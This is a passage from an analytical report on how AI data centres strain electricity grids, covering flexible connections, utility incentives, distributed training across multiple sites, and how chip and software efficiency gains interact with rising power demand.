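But a breaker can only turn the whole site off. Anuja Ratnayake, who leads the Electric Power Research Institute's work on flexible data centres, says data centre operators find this hard to accept because a sudden stop puts expensive hardware at risk. Losing a gigawatt of demand in an instant could also harm the grid. She adds that utilities insist on control because customers in demand response programmes have not always made the cuts they promised.

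Software could cut a data centre's power use gradually, with the breaker as the last resort. Mansi Shah, Emerald AI's head of product, says that utilities keep "full dispatch authority" over the company's system, but also that data centres set hard floors on their power use to protect critical work under all circumstances. These statements are hard to reconcile in the worst hours, when the headroom estimates assume that new load draws nothing from the grid. A site with a floor above zero and no batteries or generators to cover it should not count as fully flexible.

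Chris Dunlap, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, argues that binding contracts would move the risk of a shortage from households to data centre operators. Under Dunlap's proposal, a data centre would connect before grid upgrades were complete and commit to cutting its demand in grid emergencies. To test whether operators could do this, Dunlap used four years of electricity prices from 20 zones in five American grid regions. In 198 of 200 hours of stress in northern Illinois, at least one other region was operating normally and could have taken the work. The other two hours fell in one cold snap in January 2024. Dunlap estimates that data centres that mainly serve users' requests could commit to cutting about 40% of their demand by moving work and using on-site power.

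The price data show that another grid had spare electricity, but not that the company had idle chips there. The two failures also happened in the kind of weather that worries planners most. But the proposal does answer the monitor's point about whether such a promise is binding, because the commitment would be part of the contract under which the site gets its power.

Penalties could also make promises to cut power use more credible. A June order from FERC (2026) deals with a PJM proposal to charge paid demand response providers that fail to make cuts outside the emergency periods in which PJM already measures their performance. The charges would start in the 2028/29 delivery year. A charge is a weaker guarantee than a breaker, because a company with very valuable work might prefer to pay it.

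### A national rule in Ireland

Ireland makes flexibility a condition of connecting at all. Its data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. In November 2021 the national regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to consider where each proposed data centre would be, whether it would bring its own generators or storage, and whether it could reduce its demand on request. In December 2025 the regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power they ask for, and that this equipment must take part in the electricity market.

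The Irish rule is similar to PJM's rejected option of bringing new capacity. The Irish regulator could impose it because it oversees both the grid companies and the supply of electricity to customers, while in the US those powers are split between FERC and the states. But the rule is weak evidence on whether flexibility speeds up connection, because developers in Ireland don't choose between a slow firm connection and a quick flexible one, and building a power plant's worth of equipment can itself delay a project.

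### What utilities gain from building

A utility can be slow to offer flexible connections for financial reasons, even when its engineers think they work. American regulators usually let a utility recover the cost of its lines and plants from customers, plus a return on the money its shareholders invested. If shareholders fund half of a $200 million upgrade and the regulator allows them a 10% return, they earn about $10 million in the first year. If a flexible connection makes the upgrade unnecessary, they don't earn that money.

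Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that stakeholders see the utility profit model as one complication in reforming the rules for large loads. A utility's incentive to resist non-firm service is probably weaker when the service is temporary, because the utility still builds the upgrade and sells power to the data centre in the meantime. It is weaker again for a utility with more projects than it can finish, which can postpone one and spend the money on another. The incentive is strongest when the non-firm connection is permanent.

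Utilities also take the blame for blackouts and get little reward for connecting customers quickly. Data centres have reason to watch how utilities charge them. In Wisconsin, Microsoft has challenged the agreements under which two utilities would build infrastructure for its sites and recover the cost. It asked FERC to appoint a judge to help the parties settle, according to Utility Dive. The state's regulator called the agreements an improvement but "far from fully responsive" to what FERC had asked for.

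Flexible connections can still suit both the utility and the data centre. Farmer and colleagues point out that customers can end up paying for unused equipment if a utility builds for demand that never appears. A non-firm connection lets the utility see whether a data centre draws the power it asked for before committing to the largest upgrades.

### How much load has connected this way

The clearest case of a faster connection in return for flexibility is the Aligned Data Centers site in Oregon, with its 31 MW battery. The battery should save two years compared with the developer's earlier timetable. Barrow says Portland General Electric now identifies each new data centre's flexibility when it studies a connection, and that any faster connection must let the utility see and control the site's load.

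Other projects, including a 96 MW demonstration site in Manassas and a pilot in Santa Clara, are testing the tools. In Santa Clara, Silicon Valley Power serves 58 data centres within 20 square miles. The pilot's first phase will test whether the utility can see a site's load, send a signal and watch the load fall in simulated emergencies. Neither project is yet evidence that a developer received power years earlier.

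Larger developers expect to need deals that allow their power to be cut. James Kacergis of TeraWulf, which is building a 750 MW data centre called Mariner Lake, told Construction Dive that anyone who wants grid power at scale "cannot have 100% of the hours", and that if a company refuses cuts, a competitor will accept them. He also said that nobody yet knows how large or long a cut customers will tolerate.

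Companies have made commitments before the contracts are in place. The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched, promotes a figure of 100 GW for what flexible sites could add to the grid, but there is no matching list of signed connections. In April the Electric Power Research Institute agreed to work on common standards with the Open Compute Project Foundation, an industry group that shares designs for data centre equipment. Utilities and data centres still have no standard binding agreement to sign.

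Nobody appears to have published a count of the load that has connected on flexible terms. The 6.5 GW in Texas isn't such a count, because it combines connected sites with approved ones and includes loads that accepted only ordinary service terms. PJM's new registry of large loads, which took effect on October 12, could be a starting point if it records which customers have agreed to cuts. For now, the Oregon site is a documented case of tens of megawatts, while estimates of headroom are in the tens of gigawatts.

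## Spreading one training run over many sites

With distributed training, a company that can't get a 1 GW grid connection in one place could train a single model across five sites of 200 MW each. Engineers have long assumed that a large run has to take place on one campus because its chips exchange so much data.

### Why the chips usually sit together

In pre-training, thousands of chips work on one model at once. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list with one entry for every parameter (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which shows how to change the model to reduce its errors. The groups average their gradients, make the same change and begin the next step with identical copies. Engineers call this data parallelism. DeepSeek V3 needed about 235,000 such steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can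 decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Each training step needs every group's gradient, so the slowest part sets the pace. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a single bottleneck leaves all the other chips idle. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, large-scale training normally relies on fast links with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines that seldom fail. Long distances between sites can slow the links, and curtailing a site's power can take machines out of the pool.

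### The arithmetic of one step

The time it takes to send data between two sites has two parts:

time = data ÷ bandwidth + distance ÷ speed of light in the fibre

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applied this to a hypothetical 10 GW run that trains a 72-trillion-parameter model on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in 100 days. Processing more tokens per step reduces the number of steps, but past a certain point the extra tokens barely improve the gradient. Epoch AI estimated that point at 1.1 billion tokens per step by extrapolating from published experiments. The run would then take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

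Each entry in the gradient takes 16 bits, so the gradient totals 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The sites pass it around a ring in pieces, and each link carries roughly one full gradient in each direction per step. At 6 petabits per second (Pbps), sending that much data takes about 190 milliseconds. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in glass fibre, which adds 24 milliseconds over a 4,800 km network. The total is about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the step. Even if the chips sat idle during that time, the run would take only five days longer.

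Capacity matters far more than distance in this example. The table compares the proposed link with MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic; an ordinary office connection; and a private link between two data centres 83 km apart. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFiber began selling access to the private link in October 2026, and WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives that link's capacity. The last column shows the largest model whose gradient each link could carry in 5% of a 4.8-second step.

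| Link | Capacity | Time to send the 72-trillion-parameter gradient | Largest model it could keep in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 6,000 Tbps | 0.19 seconds | 90 trillion parameters |
| MAREA | 200 Tbps | 5.8 seconds | 3 trillion |
| WhiteFiber | 136 Tbps | 8.5 seconds | 2 trillion |
| Office internet | 0.01 Tbps | 32 hours | 150 million |

On the MAREA or WhiteFiber link, sending the gradient would take longer than computing it, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

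Distance matters more when the software sends the gradient in small pieces. Chips compute a gradient layer by layer, and training software usually sends each bundle of 1 to 100 megabytes as soon as it is ready, so that sending overlaps with computing. A link of 100 gigabytes per second transmits a 100-megabyte bundle in 1 millisecond, and the signal travels 200 km in that time. The signal's travel time therefore exceeds the transmission time beyond 200 km for a 100-megabyte bundle, and beyond 2 km for a 1-megabyte bundle.

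Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, simulated this for two sites with 8,192 chips between them, training a 175-billion-parameter model. Up to 10 km, computing hid almost all of the communication. At 1,000 km, a run on Nvidia's H100 chips took about 26 times as long as it did when the sites were next to each other. On the older A100, which computes about three times more slowly, it took four times as long. In a smaller test, doubling the link's bandwidth improved the overlap by less than one percentage point. They recommend distances of 10 to 100 km. (They work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and their paper makes a case for hollow-core fibre, in which light travels faster.)

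The simulation's result differs from Epoch AI's because the two calculations describe different software. The simulation exchanges each layer's gradient separately, so the delay occurs many times in each step. In Epoch AI's design, it occurs about once in a step lasting several seconds. There are few results from real runs. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart in May 2025, but does not give the slowdown.

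### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI's summary describes "a dozen sites", but the detailed design has 23. Each site is next to a gas plant with about 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, in the eastern half of the country from Illinois to Georgia. One of the plants, in Maryland, generates 2% of the electricity it could in a year. The plants' unused capacity totals 10.03 GW, so the run would need all of them.

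The network would cost little compared with the data centres and computers. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, with $290 million for 4,800 km of buried fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the computers another $150 billion. The network estimate leaves out amplifiers and doesn't list the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers by Epoch AI's specification. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, eight times the listed cost of the network but only 1.4% of the cost of buildings and computers.

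The power supply is the weaker part of the design. Epoch AI calculated each plant's unused capacity from its output over a whole year, but plants like these run mainly when demand peaks. A data centre beside one would therefore need to accept power cuts at those times or bring its own batteries and generators. Epoch AI also says these plants are unlikely to have that much capacity to offer, and treats them as a stand-in for what companies could find nearby.

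Although spreading a run costs little, Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Spreading a run depends on long links that can fail, makes saving and scheduling the run more complicated, and requires permits in many states. A single campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to spread a run mainly when it needs more than about 10 GW, using sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. One reason is that utilities are reluctant to build lines for one customer that might go bankrupt. Another is that the largest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

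### Merging the copies rarely

A company can avoid the huge links if its sites don't stay in step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site starts from the same model and trains alone for a set number of steps, *H*. It then reports how far its copy has moved:

change at a site = model at the start of the round − site's model after *H* steps

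The sites average their changes, apply the average to the shared model much as they would a gradient, and start the next round from the result. They communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so they send 1/*H* as much data. Epoch AI reports that the method's inventors raised *H* as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality.

The first version of DiLoCo still sent the whole model in one burst, and every site had to wait for the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, describes this merging step as heavy on bandwidth and fragile when one site is slow. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model one fragment at a time while training continues, but the sites still have to stay synchronized.

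Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, lets training continue without waiting for every group of chips (Douillard, Rush and colleagues 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). The method divides the model into 24 fragments and the chips into groups called learners. At each step, a central program collects one fragment from the learners that have reported, waits briefly for others, and averages the versions it has received, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. It sends the result back, and each learner replaces its own copy of that fragment. If a learner is missing, the program continues without it.

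If the 72-trillion-parameter run used this method, each site would send 48 terabits per step and could spread them over the full 4.8 seconds. That requires about 10 Tbps instead of 6,000, or 2.5 Tbps if the sites compress each number to 4 bits. The WhiteFiber link could carry that easily. Nobody has tested the method on a model near that size.

### What rare merging costs

Copies of a model trained at separate sites diverge, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending the same rule to 23 sites gives a factor of about 1.8. If that held, the 10 GW run would achieve only as much as a 5.4 GW run on one campus.

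Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator from the same kind of experiments. Merging less often reduces useful computing by 2% to 10% in the modelled runs, and compressing the updates reduces it by about 1%. Averaging many copies causes the largest loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computing effective, depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. With links of only 100 megabits per second, a run costs about three times as much as it would in one place. At that speed, sending the data takes so long that the added delay from distance makes no significant difference. The experiments had at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so the results for larger runs are extrapolations.

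Google's tests are more encouraging, at least for small numbers of sites. Douillard and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight learners and compared each with a model trained in step. The eight-learner models' average scores on text benchmarks ranged from 0.7 points worse to 0.3 points better. On image benchmarks, their averages were 0.8 to 2.1 points worse at all three sizes. In a longer run on 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better than its counterpart on both types of benchmark. Quality fell a little with 16 learners, the largest number tested.

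The largest published runs of each type are very different in size:

| Method | Run | Size | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| In step | Nvidia test, 2025 | 340 billion parameters | Two sites, 1,000 km apart |
| In step | Google's Gemini 2.5 | Not published | Several buildings, probably close together |
| Rare merging | Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72.7 billion | Volunteers' computers, over the internet |
| Asynchronous merging | Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Eight learners in four US regions |

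Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, around 200 times fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> of a leading model. It was still a large advance on the best-known training runs over the internet at the end of 2025, which were Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), Pluralis's Protocol Model (8 billion) and Nous Research's Consilience (40 billion).

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google connected the learners in its 12-billion-parameter run with ordinary links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre, and more than 20 times faster than training in step over the same links. The technical paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to train in step would reserve much more bandwidth.

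### The links that companies have built

Microsoft's effort is the most advanced one publicly known. Its data centre near Atlanta opened in October 2025 with a direct fibre connection to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*. A round trip by the shortest route would take a signal about 11 milliseconds. Microsoft has 120,000 miles of fibre dedicated to its AI network. It says the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work.

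The connection doesn't prove that one pre-training run spans both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the network as a way to assign many kinds of work, such as fine-tuning and producing synthetic data, to the site that suits each one. Those jobs need much less communication than pre-training. Microsoft says the sites can work together on a single job, but neither announcement reports the speed of a run split between them.

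Google appears to have trained across sites earlier, over shorter distances. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point to a group of Google data centres in Iowa and Nebraska about 100 km apart. They tentatively name Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained across several data centres. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google and the network suppliers Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions.

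### A local limit, not a national one

Distributed training eases the limit at the substation. In the PJM simulation, none of the four sites with line limits could host a 1 GW run without new lines, but the power available at each in every hour adds up to 1.1 GW. That sum is optimistic because the sites would share capacity on some lines.

Each site still has to go through the interconnection process. All 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would be far above PJM's 50 MW threshold for a large load, so the run would need 23 large-load applications. Splitting the run would help the developer if smaller sites needed fewer grid upgrades, or if it could drop the slowest applications and still complete the run.

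Spreading a training run over many sites does not reduce its total demand for power. Ten gigawatts spread over 23 sites uses as much of the country's spare capacity as 10 GW at one site, and it adds to peak demand on every grid that supplies it unless the sites accept cuts. If merging the copies of the model wastes computing, the company needs more power to train the same model. Dividing the load also does not fix a shortage of power plants like PJM's.

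A company would have to spread one training run over many sites only if its pre-training outgrew the largest campus it could connect to the grid. Companies can already run separate experiments and most inference at different sites. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving scores, consists of generating practice attempts, which computers far apart can do with little communication. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

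### When the grid cuts one site

Spreading a run over many sites gives it more chances to be interrupted. Suppose each of the 23 sites lost all its power for 85 hours a year, the number of hours with some cut in the Duke study's 76 GW case. A run that stopped whenever any site was down would lose 85 hours if all the cuts fell at the same time, but 23 × 85 = 1,955 hours, or 22% of the year, if they never overlapped. An asynchronous run would continue on the other sites and lose only the missing site's share of the computing. In both cases, that loss would equal 85 hours of the whole run, or 1% of the year. Different peak times in different regions help the grid, but they would increase the downtime of a run that has to stop whenever a site loses power.

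The stoppage would also affect the grid, because the other 22 sites would go idle while they waited, and their combined demand could fall by several gigawatts within seconds. Microsoft already uses filler work, power limits on its chips and on-site storage to smooth the smaller swings in power demand from its own large jobs.

A run whose sites work in step can avoid most of this if the operator knows about the cut in advance. The software can divide the text among the remaining sites and take slightly longer over each step. Epoch AI notes that this kind of training lets each site's share vary and could help manage peak loads. Douillard and colleagues assume that rearranging a run takes tens of seconds. At about 50 cuts per site per year, the 23 sites would need some 2,300 rearrangements, one for each cut and one for each return. At 30 seconds each, these would take 19 hours, or 0.2% of the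 year. The ring's traffic passes through every site, so each site's network equipment would need backup power during a cut.

Unplanned failures are a stronger reason than curtailment to train asynchronously. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that one failed every 26 seconds. The asynchronous run spent 88% of its chip time on useful work, compared with 58% for a synchronous run that could rearrange itself and 27% for one that couldn't. A grid that cut power to each site 50 times a year would interrupt the run far less often, so these figures are weak evidence about curtailment. For curtailment, the asynchronous method's advantage is that it also works over modest network links and without warning of a cut.

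The Google test that most resembles curtailment used a 2-billion-parameter model. Four learners trained throughout, and up to 12 more joined and left in a day-and-night pattern. When the number of learners doubled to eight for part of the run, an asynchronous run finished in 75% of the original time, while a synchronous run took 102%. Scores stayed about the same. The 75% is exactly what perfect use of the extra chips would give, so the timing probably leaves out some of the overhead of a real network.

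Longer absences are less well understood. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites merging over 1,000 km of fibre. The final error rose by 0.8%, within the noise, when each site missed 2% of the rounds, and by 2.4% when each missed 10%. When sites missed about a quarter of the rounds in long outages, the error rose by 16%. These results suggest that missing 85 hours a year, or 1%, would do little harm, but Reddy's main task used a model of only 22,000 parameters. In a companion test on a small language model, the long outages lasted about eight rounds. A two-hour cut would last about 60 rounds if the sites merged every 24 steps of 4.8 seconds.

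A site that has been away that long can't resume from its old copy of the model. In Decoupled DiLoCo, it copies the current model and training state from a healthy learner, which means sending three numbers for every parameter, or 48 terabits for a trillion-parameter model. A 5-gigabit-per-second link would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, longer than the average cut in the Duke study. The method allows 24 training steps for this transfer, so at Epoch AI's pace the link would need about 420 gigabits per second.

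Spreading a training run over several regions helps if their grid emergencies fall at different times. If the Duke study is right that cuts would fall mostly in summer for one Arizona utility and mostly in winter for California, a run with a site in each area would rarely lose both at once. It would still slow down during each cut, unless the company could move chips at the other site from less urgent work onto it.

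Epoch AI's 23 sites would offer less protection than one might expect from so many, because a severe cold spell in the East could cut power to many of them on the same days. Most are in PJM's territory and the rest are in neighbouring regions. The sites would also need their own backup to keep computing during a cut. Microsoft chose its Atlanta site for its reliable grid power, and left out on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips to save money and open sooner. A site built that way would have to slow down or stop whenever the grid operator cut its supply.

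## What efficiency gains do to the demand for power

Better chips, sites and software can reduce the power a training run needs, but spreading the run over many sites doesn't. Newer chips use less energy per calculation. A well-designed site loses less power to cooling and other overheads. Better software needs fewer calculations to produce a model or an answer of a given quality. Chips and software are still improving quickly, but there is little left to gain from better cooling.

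### Energy per calculation

Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips do about 40% more calculations per watt-hour each year, with a plausible range of 30% to 60%, based on nine widely used chips. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI helped write, also cites a slower trend of 26% a year across a broader set of 47 chips. Recent chips fit either trend. Nvidia's B200 does 62% more per watt than the H100 of two years earlier, or 27% a year, while Google's sixth-generation chip beat its predecessor by 67% in just over a year. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the average at 30% to 40% a year and says the gains are slowing.

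Data centres built since 2024 support the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, and by its figures power capacity has doubled every ten. Computing therefore grew 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, so computing per watt grew about 1.4 times a year. In February 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis needed 278 MW for computing equal to 200,000 H100 chips, or about 1,390 watts per H100 equivalent. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should need about 450 watts per H100 equivalent in 2028.

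Chips can probably keep improving for at least another decade. EPRI cites an estimate that the current type of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient before it reaches physical limits. Companies can also train with less precise numbers. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit would in theory double the calculations per watt, though the model may learn less well.

### Power that never reaches the chips

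Engineers measure a site's overheads by its power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = power drawn by the whole site ÷ power drawn by its computing equipment

The industry's average power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the electricity used by its computing equipment, fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022. Google reports 1.1 for its own sites. The ratio can't fall below 1, so lowering it further could save Google at most another 9% of its electricity, and less efficient cloud companies about 20%. In the 2010s, companies held down electricity use by moving work from small server rooms into efficient cloud data centres. Mytton points out that AI companies can't repeat that gain because they already use such data centres.

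Google's ratio of 1.1 is an average, but a grid operator has to plan for the site's highest demand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a ratio at peak of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) counts everything inside a server as computing equipment, including fans and ordinary processors. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws up to 1,275 watts per chip, and a large cluster needs about 1,500 watts per chip. EPRI calculates that eliminating all the server overhead would save as much power as two or three years of normal progress in chips.

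Large training runs achieve only 30% to 40% of their chips' theoretical speed. Raising that share would reduce the number of chips a run needs, but EPRI finds no clear upward or downward trend in it.

### Software and effective compute

Better algorithms and training data let a company reach the same capability with less computing. Researchers combine this gain with the growth in computing itself:

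effective compute = training compute × gain in software efficiency

If a new method matches an old model's test scores with a third of the calculations, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

The most quoted estimate is that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose data run from 2012 to 2023 and so predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) collects newer estimates by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), Ho and colleagues (2025) and Scher (2025). *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecasting post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a gain of about 4.5 times a year. The highest estimate,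 a possible 60 times a year, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Software gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* | 4.5 times | |
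| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| MIRI | 60 times | |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish how much computing they used. Comparing only two models can give an absurd rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

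Some high estimates also measure how fast other developers catch up, which is a poor guide to how fast effective compute grows at the leading companies. Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing. But Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't help a company go beyond its largest model.

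*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, algorithms account for about a factor of three a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this is close to the 2.8 from the older training data. But the price study covers running models and the older data covers training them, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

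### Why each training run still needs more power

If software needs about a third as much computing each year for the same result, companies could have trained equally good models with less power. They trained better ones instead. Epoch AI and EPRI broke down the resulting growth in the power of the largest runs:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

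Each year, training compute has grown about fourfold, the length of a training run by 26% and chip efficiency by 40%. Dividing 4 by 1.26 and 1.4 implies that the power a training run needs has grown 2.27 times a year, close to the directly measured rate of 2.2. Software doesn't enter this estimate because it changes what a calculation achieves, not how much power the calculation takes.

A longer run spreads the same work over more days, so it needs less power but the same energy. Energy per run has therefore grown about 2.9 times a year (4 ÷ 1.4). Runs can't keep getting longer. Many recent ones lasted around 100 days, and after six more years of 26% growth they would last 400. EPRI cites a calculation that if a run took more than 14 or 15 months, one that started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it.

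Epoch AI and EPRI assumed that training runs would lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. They also assumed that computing would grow 4.2 times a year and chip efficiency 33% to 52% a year. Their central forecast was that power demand would grow 2.6 times a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. Their trend line was at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. After five years, it would reach 4.1 GW at the low end of that range and 16 GW at the high end.

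The forecast treats the three trends as independent, though EPRI acknowledges they may not be. If training runs stop getting longer, companies may accept slower growth in computing instead of building bigger clusters. And if power is scarce, companies may use more efficient chips to do more computing rather than to reduce their power use.

### What companies have built since the forecast

The largest AI data centres have grown at roughly the forecast rate. These figures from Epoch AI cover the computing equipment alone, without cooling:

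| Date | Largest site | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| November 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

Epoch AI's fitted trend is growth of 2.3 times a year, but growth from the first row of the table to the fifth is about 2 times a year. The plans for 2028 imply growth of about 1.65 times a year from now on, though companies may still add to them. Including cooling, Fairwater would draw about 2.7 GW in 2028, more than the 1 to 2 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for a single training run that year.

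A site that could host such a run doesn't have to do so. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest known run in August 2026 drew just over 100 MW, about 20 times as much as GPT-3 in 2020, which is growth of about 1.6 times a year. On the trend of 2.2 times a year, the largest run would have reached nearly 300 MW by then.

Companies may have trained larger models without publishing the details, or they may have used the new capacity for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which favours the second explanation. The August 2025 forecast has predicted the largest sites well, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it for individual training runs.

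### Why total use rises while each task gets cheaper

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. One reason is that people now give AI much larger tasks. The IEA compared the energy chips use for several kinds of work. All four rows use a version of the same mid-sized model.

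| Task | Energy used by the chips |
|---|---|
| Text reply | 0.05 Wh |
| Text reply with reasoning | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent task with four to six calls to the model | 1.14 Wh |
| The same agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh |

Reasoning multiplies the energy for a reply by about 150 because the model writes a long chain of intermediate steps. An agent task with reasoning uses 1,000 times as much energy as a reply without reasoning, so even if efficiency improved tenfold each year for three years, the task would still use as much energy as that reply does now. The IEA describes the agent figures as indicative because agents vary so much.

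Agents also reread their own work, because the model processes the whole session again each time an agent opens a file or runs a command. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step task produces 100,000 new tokens but makes the model reread almost 5 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) describes a user whose coding agent processed 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks, mostly by rereading. Software stores earlier results to reduce this computation, and the article assumes that a stored token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one.

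A chatbot user has to read each reply before asking the next question, which limits how much computing one person can demand. Agents can work for hours unattended, and the IEA notes that this separates demand for computing from human attention.

### Testing for a rebound effect

When something becomes more efficient, people often use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises. This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

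The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI work grew per user. If energy per task fell tenfold, total electricity use in AI data centres rose 1.5 times, and all of that electricity went to users' tasks, the data centres would have done 15 times as much work of a fixed kind. The major AI companies reported three times as many users, so the work done per user would have grown fivefold.

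Most of the potential saving therefore went into extra work. Without the efficiency gains, work and electricity use would have grown at the same rate. So the gains reduced electricity use if work would otherwise have grown by more than 50%, and increased it if work would have grown by less.

Growth of more than 50% seems likely, since better models attracted many of the new users. But cheap answers let companies offer the free chatbots that most users rely on, so the growth in users is partly a rebound. The calculation also ignores training, which uses a large share of the electricity. The figures show a strong rebound but can't establish the Jevons paradox.

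DeepSeek is a similar case. The Chinese company trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computing Meta had used for a comparable one. After its reasoning model R1 became popular in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced substantial increases in AI investment for that year, according to EPRI. More efficient training didn't reduce their spending, although they may have already planned the increases.

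The rebound is complete when a company wants more computing than it can power. The company will use every watt that a better chip saves to run more chips, so its demand on the grid won't fall. Efficiency then determines how much computing the company gets from the power it has.

### What would happen if power stopped growing

Suppose the power available for AI stayed at today's level. Computing would still grow 1.4 times a year as better chips replaced older ones, and software would add 2.8 times at the cautious rate:

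1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 times more effective compute a year

If power also grew 2.3 times a year, as it does at the largest sites, effective compute would grow 9 times a year. If power were frozen, effective compute would still grow, but several things would keep its growth below the 3.9 times a year that efficiency gains alone would give.

A company benefits from more efficient chips only when it installs them. While its power supply is growing, it can add new chips and keep the old ones, but if its power is frozen, it has to switch off old chips to make room. Suppose a company under a freeze starts with only the newest chips and replaces a fifth of them each year, measured by power. If the first year's replacements do 1.4 times as much computing per watt, its total computing grows by 8% that year (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.08).

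| Year of the freeze | Growth in computing | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 times | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 1.18 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 3.6 times |
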